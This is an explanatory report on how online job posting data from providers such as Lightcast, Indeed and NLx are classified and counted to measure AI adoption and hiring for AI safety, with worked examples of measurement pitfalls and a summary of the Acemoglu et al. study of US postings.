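# Job posting data as a measure of AI adoption and of hiring for AI safety and security

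## What is job posting data, and what is it supposed to reveal about AI?

Job posting data are large collections of online job advertisements that companies and public bodies gather and sort so that researchers can count them. Employers, colleges and economists have used them for more than a decade to track demand for particular skills. Researchers, central banks and forecasters now also use them to judge how fast firms are adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and how many people firms and AI laboratories want to hire to make it safe, secure and accountable.

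Job posting data is appealing because few firms publish how much AI they use, what they spend on it or how many of their staff work on its safety. The Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the regional banks of the US central bank, surveyed managers to learn what firms spend. Job advertisements are public and dated, and they are detailed because employers want suitable people to apply. O'Kane adds in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact* that AI belongs to no single industry or occupation, so statistics organised by industry tend to miss it, while a request for an AI skill can appear in an advertisement for almost any job. O'Kane wrote as research director of Lightcast, a company that sells the data.

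### The providers

Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, is the provider that academic researchers use most. Its software copies postings from company career pages, job boards and sites that republish other sites' advertisements. Lightcast's *Job Postings* page puts the number of websites at more than 65,000, a figure that many papers repeat. Its fuller account, *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, now gives over 220,000, counting historical as well as current sources. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that the collection holds more than 435 million postings since 2010 for the United States alone.

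Many of the advertisements that Lightcast collects are duplicates, because employers and job boards post the same job on several sites. The company compares job title, employer and location, and treats matches within 60 days as one posting. This removes up to 80% of the collected advertisements. The 60-day limit is a convention, and it can cause one job to be counted more than once. In Lightcast's own example, a job that an employer advertised every day for a year on different sites would appear in the data six times.

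The job site Indeed, which has versions for more than 60 national markets, works in a similar way. Employers post to it directly, and it also gathers advertisements from elsewhere. Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm, says that Indeed removes duplicates to spare job seekers the repetition, not to count available jobs accurately. The St. Louis Fed republishes Indeed's general US index, which anyone can look up. FRED's *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) gives 103.45 for 18 September 2026, where 100 is the level on 1 February 2020. In Australia, the job site SEEK publishes its own monthly index. For China, *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) draws on over 200 million postings from the recruitment sites Zhaopin, 51job and Liepin between 2015 and 2023.

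The main non-commercial source in the United States is the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a partnership between an employers' association and the association of state workforce agencies. More than 300,000 employers supply it with job advertisements. In _Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus_, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) processed 155 million of these advertisements and published the tools they used. They did this partly because they distrusted the commercial providers, which generally keep their methods for turning text into data as trade secrets.

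Meisenbacher and colleagues know of only one independent comparison of job posting providers, which a University of Virginia team made in 2019. In a sample from one region, the data from Burning Glass (now part of Lightcast) held 24% more advertisements than NLx, but 29% of them were duplicates, against 6% in NLx. After removing duplicates, Burning Glass had about 88 advertisements for every 94 in NLx. The two sources' counts by region still had a correlation of 0.996, which means they showed almost the same geographic pattern. Lightcast may well have improved its cleaning since, but the total number of jobs reported may still depend on the provider.

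A researcher studying one company can read its career page instead of using a data provider. This is practical for an AI laboratory, which has few enough openings to read one by one.

### What a record contains

Lightcast extracts up to 70 items from each posting, including the employer, job title, occupation, location, required education and experience, and skills. Postings list an average of 13 skills, according to an earlier version of Lightcast's methodology. For AI, the full text of the advertisement matters more than these fields, because a tool or duty may be mentioned only there.

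Some fields in job posting data rest on assumptions. Lightcast treats a job as full-time if the advertisement does not specify, and as permanent unless the wording suggests otherwise. If an employer lists several cities, only the first is recorded. In the raw NLx records, 38.7% of advertisements lack the employer's name, which makes it harder to measure what share of firms are hiring for AI. Meisenbacher and colleagues recovered most of the missing names from the text, and nearly all of them for the years after 2018.

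The best-known gap is pay, which Lightcast records only when the employer advertises it. In the Lightcast sample used in *Pay and Beyond* (2025), about 35% of postings listed a salary, and the share was almost the same whether or not the job asked for AI skills. Meisenbacher and colleagues found pay in 10% to 13% of NLx advertisements before 2022 and in 39.6% by May 2025. Estimates of how much AI skills raise pay therefore leave out most of the jobs, and comparisons over time compare a small group of employers with a much larger one.

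A job posting record doesn't show whether anyone applied, how many people the employer hired, or what the new hires went on to do.

### Posting, vacancy, hire and headcount

Postings, vacancies, hires and headcount are different quantities. A posting is one online job advertisement. A vacancy is an unfilled job that an employer is trying to fill. A hire is a person who joins the payroll, and headcount is the number of people on it.

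Job postings do not correspond exactly to vacancies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, which covers the main US survey of vacancies, counts a job as open only if a specific position exists with work available, the work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. A sign in the window or word of mouth counts as recruiting, so some vacancies are never posted online. One posting may also cover several vacancies, or stay online after the employer has filled the job, and some employers advertise jobs that they do not intend to fill soon. Lightcast itself describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing".

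A vacancy is also different from a hire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a job stops being an opening once a candidate accepts an offer, but does not count as a hire until the person reports for work. Hires are a poor guide to headcount, because people also leave. US employers made 5.4 million hires in October 2026 and lost 5.2 million workers, according to the official figures in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026), so headcount rose by roughly 0.2 million. Similarly, if a safety team posts ten jobs in a year, it may mean that the team grew by ten or that it replaced ten people who left.

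The 7.7 million openings in that headline are a stock, counted on the last business day of the month, while the hires are a flow, counted over the whole month. Dividing hires by openings does not give the proportion of openings that employers filled, because a job that opened on the 3rd and was filled on the 20th is counted as a hire but never as an opening.

Job posting data can also measure either a flow or a stock. SEEK (2026) counts only new advertisements each month, which is a flow, while the official Australian survey counts the stock of vacancies on a single Friday each quarter (Australian Bureau of Statistics, *Job Vacancies, Australia methodology*, 2026). Lightcast offers "Newly Posted", a flow, and "Active", which is close to a stock because it counts every posting live at some point in the month, including those left over from earlier months.

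The choice can change an AI figure a great deal. In a steady market,

postings open at a given time ≈ new postings per month × average months open.

The AI posting share is AI postings divided by all postings, and it depends on whether you count the postings added each month (the flow) or those open at a given time (the stock). Suppose a company posts 100 advertisements for AI engineers and 100 for sales staff every month, and the engineering ones stay open for three months and the sales ones for one. The AI share is 50% of the flow but 75% of the stock, because 300 engineering advertisements are open at any time, compared with 100 for sales. Jobs that are hard to fill count for more in the stock, and AI jobs have been hard to fill for long periods. The stock also depends on how long the data provider keeps counting an old advertisement. Lightcast's earlier methodology set the limit at 60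 days, and its current one sets it at 120.

### From a decision to work done

Suppose an insurer decides in January to use AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to handle simple claims. In February the finance department approves money for two engineers. The job posting goes online in March and reaches the Lightcast database within a day or two. The engineers start in June, and the system settles its first claim in September. The posting appears two months after the decision and six months before the system is first used. It shows that the insurer has funded a plan to use AI, which is stronger evidence of adoption than a chief executive's speech but weaker evidence than a working system.

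Any of these steps can fail, most often because the insurer has no need to advertise. It could buy finished software, in which case any new engineering jobs would appear at the supplier. It could train its existing claims handlers. It could bring in a consultancy, whose staff official statistics count under the consultancy, not the insurer. *Pay and Beyond* names internal training and outside contractors as the two routes that its posting data cannot capture. A Census Bureau questionnaire on OMB.report asks businesses what they changed in order to use AI, and hiring AI-trained staff is one option alongside computing equipment, cloud services, new workflows and outside vendors.

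Survey answers suggest that few businesses hire new staff when they adopt AI. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith 2026) reports what AI-using businesses in that state told the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026. Of these businesses, 63% had made no operational change, 16% had trained current staff, 7% had acquired new equipment, and 1% had hired new staff. If that is typical, a count of specialist AI hiring would miss nearly every small adopter.

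Surveys by the New York Fed, which cover New York and northern New Jersey, show a higher share of firms hiring. Among service firms already using AI in 2025, 35% had retrained workers and 11% had hired more, according to Fortune (2025). TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* reports that in the 2026 round, about 13% of service firms had hired more people because of AI. Different survey questions probably explain part of the gap with North Carolina's 1%, since a firm may hire extra salespeople because of AI without hiring anyone to work on AI. But retraining was more common than hiring in both places. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) found that retraining was still the main way firms adjusted, in a year when the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to more than 60%.

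*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) tested the first link directly in an experiment in Germany. Researchers gave some employers information about automation, then tracked their advertisements on the Federal Employment Agency's vacancy site. These employers revised their beliefs and their intentions to adopt AI, but they were as likely as the others to post a vacancy between April and August 2025. Four months is a short time to budget for a new plan, so the result does not rule out a later effect. It does mean that postings can stay flat even when managers have changed their minds.

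A firm's job postings may show that it uses AI even if it creates no AI jobs. For example, when a copywriter resigns, the advertisement for a replacement may ask for experience with a chatbot. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses such mentions to locate generative AI, which produces text or images, within firms. According to the paper, these mentions miss some use by individual workers but probably reflect the firm's official policy.

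### Capability, diffusion and safety investment

People who quote AI job posting figures often have capability, diffusion or safety investment in mind. Capability is what AI systems can do, which developers and outside testers measure by giving the systems tasks. Diffusion is the spread of AI use across firms, occupations and countries. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that organisations put into preventing AI from causing harm.

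Job postings are only indirect evidence of what AI can do. A developer can release a much better model without any immediate change in employers' postings. O'Kane notes that a change in AI doesn't appear in this data until employers start requesting it as a skill. Data providers then have to recognise the request. Lightcast, for example, added "Generative AI Agents" to its list of skills in January 2025, and afterwards searched its older postings for the term as well. A rise in postings about agents is therefore evidence that employers want people who can work with agents, but it doesn't measure how well the agents perform.

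Job postings are more closely connected to AI's diffusion, which can itself be measured in several ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, which gives large firms more weight. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for their tasks, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that 2.3% of postings were for jobs in which the person hired would be expected to use AI tools. This is compatible with the 18% because one figure is a share of advertisements and the other a share of firms, and a company that uses AI every day may mention it in only one advertisement out of fifty. The 2.3% can be used for comparisons between this year and last, or between banks and hospitals,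 provided that the counting method stays the same.

Job postings reveal little about investment in AI safety beyond staffing, and three kinds of staff need to be counted separately. AI safety staff study and reduce harmful behaviour in AI systems, mostly at developers and research bodies. AI security staff protect those systems from attack and misuse. AI governance staff handle rules, risk and compliance inside an organisation that uses AI. O'Kane, citing a 2023 study by Lightcast and the OECD, reports that terms such as "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" appeared in under 2% of AI postings in each of 14 countries, and in 0.5% in the United States. These figures show how rarely employers asked AI recruits for such knowledge at the time, but not what share of spending went to safety, because, as O'Kane notes, the method does not track funding. For example, a laboratory that moved twenty of its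 own researchers onto safety work and gave them more computing power would substantially increase its investment without posting a job.

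## How is a posting counted as being about AI, agents or safety?

To produce a figure such as "2.5% of US job postings ask for AI skills", the provider collects advertisements, removes duplicates, matches employers' names, classifies each advertisement from its text and adds up the results. Classification usually affects the figure most and is the step researchers disagree about most, but mistakes in the other steps can change the figure too.

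### From advertisement to count

Lightcast writes a separate program for each website to copy new advertisements. The programs visit frequently updated sites most often. They keep returning for up to 14 days, so the count for the latest fortnight is slightly too low when it first appears.

The same software skips advertisements that it has already copied from that site, which removes some duplicates before Lightcast compares postings across sites. A provider that missed duplicates would overstate the AI share if, for example, software companies advertised each job on five sites and restaurants used only one. Lightcast also discards about 1% of postings each month as noise, including pyramid schemes and some advertisements for gig work and trucking.

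Lightcast also standardizes employers' names. It strips endings such as "Inc." and "LLC", matches the rest to its own list of companies and usually assigns subsidiaries to the parent, so "Walmart Canada" becomes Walmart and a job posting from TikTok is assigned to ByteDance. This step doesn't change the total number of AI postings, but it affects any count of firms. A bank that appears under three spellings would be counted as three employers, perhaps only one of which hires for AI. Dahlhaus, Ellwanger and colleagues (2025), in *From Online Job Postings to Economic Insights*, had to improve existing language-processing software to handle inconsistent company names before they could link Canadian postings to companies.

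After classifying the postings, the provider adds them up for a period. Indeed averages its AI share over the previous seven days to smooth out daily swings, while the best-known figures from Lightcast cover a whole year. Lightcast reclassifies its entire archive every month with its newest software, so the 2019 count downloaded today may differ from the one downloaded last year.

### Keyword lists

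The simplest way to classify a posting is to search its text for certain terms. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the Indeed AI Tracker measures the share of postings that contain at least one term from a list. The published examples are "Machine Learning", "Data Science" and "Artificial Intelligence" for AI in general, and "Generative AI", "Large Language Models" and "Chat GPT" for generative AI.

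A keyword list is easy to run and check. Anyone with the list and the text can repeat the count and see which word caused a posting to qualify. Readers can also dispute the choice of words, which is harder when a trained model classifies the postings. For example, they might object to counting "Data Science" as an AI term, because some data scientists do ordinary statistics. In December 2025, 45% of Indeed's data and analytics postings mentioned AI, against about 15% in marketing and 9% in human resources. Some of that 45% probably comes from counting data science as AI.

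O'Kane warns that keyword searches are prone to false positives and need substantial quality review. An advertisement for a receptionist may contain "artificial intelligence" only because the employer describes itself as an AI company. Indeed has studied this problem by sorting mentions by context. Short keywords can also match ordinary words in other languages, such as "ai" in Italian. Keyword searches also miss postings that name a new product not yet on the keyword list or describe the work without using any of the listed terms.

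### Skill taxonomies

A skill taxonomy is a fixed list of skills, each with an official name and a set of synonyms, abbreviations and older names. Lightcast keeps one with more than 34,000 entries. Its software splits the text of a posting into words, looks for sequences that may indicate a skill and uses the surrounding words to decide which skill the employer means. "AWS", for example, can stand for Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. The software then gives each match a confidence score and keeps the matches that score above a threshold.

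Lightcast marks part of the taxonomy as AI skills. A job that requires any one of them counts as an AI job, according to Lightcast's *How Can We Understand AI?* The main user of this definition is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). For the 2026 edition, Lightcast added 24 skills and a new cluster for agentic AI, bringing the total to more than 300 skills in 10 clusters, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Lightcast's *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* instead gives a total of over 350 skills.

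The main advantages over a plain keyword search are that it matches different wordings to the same skill and can use context to rule out some false matches. The clusters also let researchers count machine learning separately from robotics or generative AI. But the one-skill rule counts very different jobs the same way. O'Kane's examples are a software engineer who builds a machine learning model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT to help with copyediting. She presents this breadth as flexibility, since researchers can separate developers from users afterwards, but the headline percentage includes both.

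The rule also counts an ordinary posting as an AI posting if it contains a single fashionable phrase. O'Kane describes how researchers have addressed this by dividing AI skills into "generic" and "specific" ones and requiring at least one specific skill. A posting that mentions "neural networks" would then count, but one that mentions only "artificial intelligence" might not. This stricter rule may miss real AI jobs whose advertisements use only general language, as many advertisements for non-technical staff do.

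A cluster's name can also be misleading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the "AI agent" cluster at 0.23% of US postings in 2025. The cluster includes ChatGPT, chatbots, conversational AI and Microsoft Copilot (an office assistant). These four made up about 67% of the cluster's skill mentions in 2024 and about 37% in 2025. Terms that clearly concern agents, such as "agentic AI", "multi-agent systems" and LangGraph (a tool for building agents), made up roughly half in 2025. An advertisement for an office manager who knows ChatGPT can therefore be counted as a posting about agents.

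Lightcast later reorganised the list in version 10 of its taxonomy, released on 23 October 2026. This version puts AI skills in one category with 12 subcategories and separates "AI Copilots and Chatbots" from "Autonomous Agents and Reinforcement Learning". The change helps anyone counting postings about agents, although the second label also covers reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward that is much older than current agents and has other uses.

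Safety is harder to find in either version. The AI Index has a cluster for "AI ethics, governance, and regulations", and version 10 has a subcategory called "AI Strategy, Governance and Ethics". The newer label could cover both a consultant who plans a company's AI purchases and a specialist who checks whether its systems treat customers fairly. None of the 12 subcategories has safety or security in its name, so researchers who want to count those jobs have to choose individual skills or write their own keyword lists.

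### Job titles

Another approach is to look only at the job title. Indeed Hiring Lab's *AI Is No Longer Just a Tech Occupation Story* (2026) did this for the United States and five European countries. Indeed groups similar titles under a common label, so "Applied AI Engineer" and "AI Engineer – Urgently Needed" both become "AI Engineer". It then calls a label "AI-touched" if at least five of its postings in a calendar quarter have "AI", "GenAI", "AGI" or "artificial intelligence", or the local equivalent, in the employer's original title.

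The reasoning is that employers mention AI in the body of a posting for many reasons, but put it in a title deliberately. The five-posting threshold removes unusual titles that appear in fewer than five postings. By this measure, the United States had 822 AI-touched titles in the first quarter of 2026, up from 264 in the first quarter of 2022. The 822 titles made up 8.3% of all titles with at least five postings, and about 63% of them were outside technology occupations.

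The 8.3% is a share of job titles, so it cannot be compared with a share of postings. An occupation with five AI titles among 5,000 advertisements counts as much as "AI Engineer". Because the threshold is a fixed number, it is also easier to reach in a large market. If 0.5% of accountant advertisements have AI in the title, the occupation passes in a country with 2,000 accountant advertisements, where ten have AI in the title, but not in a country with 600, where three do. This may explain part of the gap between the United States and the Netherlands, where the figure was 2.2%.

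Searching only titles also misses many relevant jobs. Indeed's list of English terms matches neither "machine learning engineer" nor "alignment researcher", a common name for someone who works on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. False positives are rarer than in full text, but they still occur. One of Indeed's examples is "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", where the AI seems to be something the employer offers to the agent. Indeed left out Italy because "ai" means "to the" or "at the" in Italian and appears in many unrelated titles.

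### Trained classifiers and language models

Word matching misses requirements that an employer implies but doesn't name. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, the study of Chinese postings, gives the example of a job that requires the ability to publish in leading international journals. This takes English and academic writing, but neither term appears in the posting. The number of skills counted also depends on how the employer words the posting. A conventional count would record three skills for "Python and R for data analysis" but one for a request for relevant data analysis software, though the two jobs may be identical.

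The researchers trained a model to match sentences in job advertisements to skills by meaning instead of by particular words. The model turns each sentence, and each of 13,939 skill names from a European classification, into a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training places a sentence close to the skills it implies and far from the others, a technique called contrastive learning. The software then classifies a new sentence by finding the skill names nearest to it. There were too few hand-labelled advertisements to train on, so the researchers used a large language model to generate realistic sentences for the skills. They applied the trained model to 14 million postings by Chinese listed companies from 2018 to 2022 to measure all kinds of skills. They measured the companies' AI capability separately, from patents.

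A classifier of this kind can recognise a request for AI skills in unfamiliar wording, but it can also infer a skill that the employer never wanted. The number of skills it finds depends on how similar a sentence must be to a skill name for the software to accept the match. Invented training sentences may also be tidier than real advertisements. A misclassified posting may contain no single word that explains the error, so errors are harder to find and correct than in a keyword list.

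Researchers can also give a language model the whole posting and ask whether the person hired would build AI, use it or do neither. This suits the question better than keyword matching because the model can consider whether a mention is part of the company description or the duties. It costs more per posting, so a sensible compromise is to filter by keyword first and have the model read only the matches, though it will then miss any relevant postings that the filter excludes. Changing the model can also change the answers for identical postings, so a series over time needs to use the same model for every year, or all the years need to be rerun when the model changes.

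Language models can also help write the list of skills. In *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026) clustered similar pieces of text from job postings, then used language-model tools to label the clusters and arrange them in a hierarchy. A taxonomy built this way can include new terms as soon as employers use them, rather than only after a company's editors add them.

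### Posting share, adopting-firm share and AI intensity

Once each posting has a label, researchers can summarise the results in at least three ways:

AI posting share = AI postings ÷ all postings

Adopting-firm share = firms with at least one AI posting ÷ all firms with postings

AI intensity of a firm = the firm's AI postings ÷ all the firm's postings

The following invented economy has five employers and 1,000 postings.

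| Employer | All postings | AI postings | AI intensity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software company | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Bank | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Hospital | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Supermarket chain | 480 | 0 | 0% |
| Builder | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | |

The posting share is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The adopting-firm share is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The average AI intensity is 9%, because the software company's 40% counts as much as the supermarket's zero. If we weight each firm's intensity by its number of postings, the average equals the posting share of 5%. All these figures are correct, and a headline writer could choose any of them.

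The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose every employer posts the same total number of advertisements the next year, but the software company's AI postings fall from 40 to 20, while the supermarket and the builder each post their first. The posting share falls from 5% to 3.2% and average intensity falls to about 6%, but the adopting-firm share rises to 100%. By these measures, total demand for AI staff has fallen even though AI has spread to more employers.

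Actual AI hiring is also uneven across sectors. According to Stanford HAI, 13.2% of US postings in the information sector, which includes software publishers, listed AI skills in 2025, compared with 1.7% in retail. A hiring freeze at large technology companies could therefore lower the overall share of postings that list AI skills, even if many smaller firms elsewhere were starting to hire for AI.

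### Precision, recall and rare categories

A classifier's recall is the share of relevant postings that it finds, and its precision is the share of the postings it flags that are relevant. If relevant postings are rare, a classifier can have high recall and a very low rate of false alarms and still have poor precision.

If 2,000 of 1,000,000 postings are about AI agents, a classifier with 90% recall finds 1,800 of them. If it also wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 998,000, it adds 998 false positives, for a total of 2,798. Its precision is then 1,800 ÷ 2,798, or 64%, and the count is 40% too high even though the classifier missed 200 real cases.

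In general, if p is the true share of relevant postings, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate,

precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

If 50,000 of the million postings were relevant, which is closer to the share for AI as a whole, the same classifier would return about 45,000 correct hits and 950 wrong ones, an error of only 2%. If 200 of the postings concerned AI safety, it would find 180 of them and add about 1,000 others, so 85% of the hits would be wrong. Reading an AI laboratory's career page by hand avoids this problem, which is one reason to study safety hiring there instead of in a national database.

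False positives also distort measured growth. If the number of true agent postings doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, the classifier would find 3,600 of them and about 996 false ones. The measured count would rise from 2,798 to 4,596, an increase of 64% instead of 100%. This assumes a constant false positive rate. If more companies begin to praise AI in their standard company description, false positives will increase too and may create a trend that isn't there.

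False positives distort counts of firms more than counts of postings, because one is enough to classify a firm as an AI adopter. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a supermarket chain with 480 postings, none of them for AI jobs, has a 38% chance of at least one false positive. A company with 1,000 such postings has a 63% chance. Large employers are therefore more likely than small ones to be wrongly counted as adopters. Requiring two or three AI postings per firm reduces the problem but excludes small firms hiring a single AI specialist.

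A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true number = (hits − f × all postings) ÷ (r − f).

In the agents example this gives (2,798 − 1,000) ÷ 0.899, or 2,000. The rates used in this calculation have to be estimated. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since reading 200 randomly chosen hits gives a figure accurate to within about seven percentage points. Recall is much harder, because the 200 missed postings lie among more than 997,000 that the classifier rejected, and a person would have to read about 5,000 of those to find one. A stricter rule doesn't solve this problem. If requiring two agent-related terms cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% but lowered recall to 70%, the count would include only about 100 false hits but miss 600 real postings.

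### Why Lightcast and Indeed give different levels

Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that 2.5% of US postings mentioned AI skills in 2025, though it also gives the figure as 2.6%. Stanford HAI's more exact figure is 2.56%. Indeed's tracker was at 4.2% in December 2025, above its previous peak of 3.3% in 2022. It rose to 5.4% at the end of April 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026), and to 5.9% in June, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The Big Picture* (2026).

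Timing explains some of the gap between 2.5% and 4.2%. Lightcast's figure covers all of 2025, while Indeed's comes from the end of the year, after its AI share had risen quickly. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that the share was still below its 2022 peak in June 2025. An average of Indeed's readings for the whole year would be closer to Lightcast's figure. The two companies also collect different advertisements and define AI differently. Indeed looks for words in the posting, including "Data Science", while Lightcast looks for a listed skill in a suitable context. No published comparison applies both definitions to the same postings, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap.

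The effect of definition is easier to see within one set of data. Stanford HAI's figures for US postings in 2025 all come from Lightcast:

| A posting counts if it lists a skill from | Share of all US postings |
|---|---:|
| Any AI cluster | 2.56% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1.70% |
| Machine learning | 0.99% |
| Generative AI | 0.41% |
| AI agent | 0.23% |
| AI ethics, governance and regulations | 0.05% |

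The narrowest of these definitions gives a figure about one-fiftieth the size of the broadest, so a percentage of "AI jobs" means little unless the method is given. The clusters overlap because one posting can list several skills, so adding them would count many postings more than once.

### When the skill list changes

Lightcast updates the list of AI skills used to count AI postings each year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the AI Index series. Employers keep inventing new terms, so a fixed list would miss more AI postings over time. However, changing the list can make the latest count harder to compare with earlier ones.

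Suppose 1,800 of 100,000 postings match the old list of AI terms in 2024. In 2025, 2,300 of 100,000 match the old list and another 200 match only newly added terms. The reported share rises from 1.8% to 2.5%, an increase of 39%. With an unchanged list, it would have risen to 2.3%, an increase of 28%. A new term raises the total only when it matches postings that no existing term matched. If nearly every posting that mentions "agentic AI" also mentions machine learning, adding "agentic AI" hardly changes the overall AI share, though it has a large effect on the agent cluster.

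Lightcast reclassifies its old postings too, so the years within one edition are comparable, but the figures for past years change from one edition to the next. Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gave the US share for 2024 as 1.79%. The Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees* (2025), which also used Lightcast data, gave 1.7%. Lightcast said in 2026 that the share had reached 2.5%, up 55% in a year, which implies about 1.6% for 2024. Comparing the 2.56% in the new AI Index with the 1.79% in the old one gives growth of 43%, while Lightcast, using its revised figures for both years, reports 55%.

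Moving a skill from one cluster to another can change the figures for both clusters without changing the total. The 2025 edition treated ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as generative AI skills, but the 2026 edition lists them under AI agents. Differences between the two editions' generative AI figures therefore reflect this reclassification as well as any change in hiring.

The differences are larger in some other countries. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the latest figure rose from 1.24% to 3.31% for Spain, but fell from 1.15% to 1.13% for Germany, from 1.25% to 1.04% for the Netherlands and from 1.06% to 0.84% for Austria. Yet Stanford HAI reports that most countries reached new peaks in 2025. Some of these changes may be real, but Lightcast also introduced a new model for recognising skills in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch on 22 November 2025, and told customers to expect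 the results to shift.

The AI share also changes when the total number of postings is revised. Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst* reports that the company added national-level postings to its international data in February 2025. This raised Austria's yearly totals for 2020 to 2024 by 28% to 63%. If none of the postings added for 2024 mentioned AI, that year's 28% increase would by itself reduce an AI share of 1.06% to 0.83%.

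Stanford HAI says in a footnote that historical counts may differ from those it published before, but that year-to-year trends remain consistent. It is reasonable to rely on this when every year's figure comes from the same edition, but not when the figures are combined from several. Even within one edition, a list updated for the vocabulary of 2026 may recognise recent AI jobs better than those of 2012, which would exaggerate long-run growth.

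Version 10 of the taxonomy makes another break likely. It merges more than 1,000 skills, including "Robotic Systems" into "Robotics" and "Deep Learning Methods" into "Deep Learning". The 2026 AI Index has separate clusters for robotics and autonomous driving, but the new AI category has no subcategory named after either. If the next AI Index uses that category to define AI, postings that mention only robotics could drop out of the total even if employers still want the same skills.

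## Why would a firm that adopts AI leave a trace in its job postings?

A firm that wanted to use AI in the 2010s usually needed someone who could build it. A bank that wanted software to detect fraud, for instance, had to gather past payments, train a model on them, connect the model to its payment system and keep it accurate as criminals changed their methods. If the bank didn't already employ people who could do this, it had to advertise for them.

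*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) argues that firms adopting AI leave "footprints" when they hire specialists in fields such as machine learning or image recognition, so researchers can partly identify adoption from job postings. Other researchers have since applied the argument to India and, with changes, to generative AI.

### The specialist-hiring assumption

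Acemoglu and colleagues set out the argument in a model. An establishment produces its output by completing tasks, and either workers or algorithms can do each one. To run the algorithms, it needs AI capital, meaning software and machines bought from outside, and its own AI workers to program and maintain them. It needs the two in fixed proportions:

AI services = the smaller of AI capital and in-house AI workers.

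An establishment with enough software for ten units of work but enough engineers for only four can do only four. Using more AI therefore always takes more AI workers, and an establishment without AI workers cannot use AI.

The model also predicts which establishments will hire them. An establishment's exposure is the share of its work that went into tasks that AI has since become able to do. When AI improves, the hiring of AI workers rises in proportion to exposure. The effect on other workers is

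change in other employment = exposure × (−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π),

where π is the proportion by which AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over, ρ is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices, and ε is how strongly sales respond to price. The −1 represents the work that algorithms take over, and the rest represents the extra work that comes from selling more at a lower price. Suppose exposure is 10%, AI cuts costs by 30% and the establishment passes on the whole saving. If ε is 3, other employment falls by 4%. If ε is 5, it rises by 2%. The theory therefore leaves open whether AI reduces other hiring.

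### What US postings showed

The researchers used Lightcast's US postings for 2007 and for January 2010 to October 2018. Under their main definition, an AI posting asked for any of 33 skills, such as neural networks or machine translation. They treated all of a firm's postings in one local labour market as one establishment. They left out the information sector and professional and business services because firms there often sell AI, and may hire machine learning engineers to build products for other firms to adopt.

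They could not simply compare establishments that posted AI jobs with those that didn't, because a thriving business may hire more people of every kind. In the raw data, AI hiring and other hiring did rise together. Instead, they estimated each establishment's exposure from the occupations it had advertised in 2010–12, before AI hiring took off. They did this with three published indices that score occupations:

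- Felten, Raj and Seamans asked online workers how relevant nine areas of AI progress, such as image recognition, were to 52 human abilities, and weighted the abilities by their importance in each occupation.
- Webb measured how far the wording of AI patents overlaps with descriptions of the tasks in each job.
- Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rated tasks against 23 criteria for their suitability for machine learning, which gives high scores to some tasks that AI could not yet do.

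An establishment's exposure was the average score of the occupations it advertised, weighted by the number of postings for each. The researchers tested whether exposure predicted the change in an establishment's postings between 2010–12 and 2016–18. The table shows the approximate change associated with exposure one standard deviation higher, among establishments in the same industry and area that belonged to firms of similar size. On the Felten index, one standard deviation is about the difference in exposure between finance and mining.

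| Exposure index | AI postings | Other postings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | +9.2% | −11.9% |
| Webb | +3.2% | −6.7% |
| Suitability for machine learning | −2.2% | +2.1% (not statistically significant) |

The Felten results were the most stable. The increase in AI postings was 16% without any controls and about 17% when Acemoglu and colleagues compared establishments within the same firm. The Webb results almost disappeared once they controlled for how many sales and administrative jobs an establishment had. The third index gives those jobs high scores, but establishments with many of them hired few AI specialists. Acemoglu and colleagues gave this index less weight, partly because it predicted AI hiring poorly. Another reason, which didn't depend on that result, was that an index of what AI might do soon is a poor guide to what firms were adopting at the time.

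The timing also fits the argument. AI exposure, measured by the Felten index, had no detectable relation to non-AI hiring between 2010 and 2014, when AI postings were growing slowly. Between 2014 and 2018, when AI postings surged, a one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with about 12% fewer non-AI postings. More exposed establishments also dropped more of the skills they used to request in non-AI postings and, in most comparisons, added more new ones. These changes are useful evidence because they appear in postings that don't mention AI, and they suggest that the work itself was changing.

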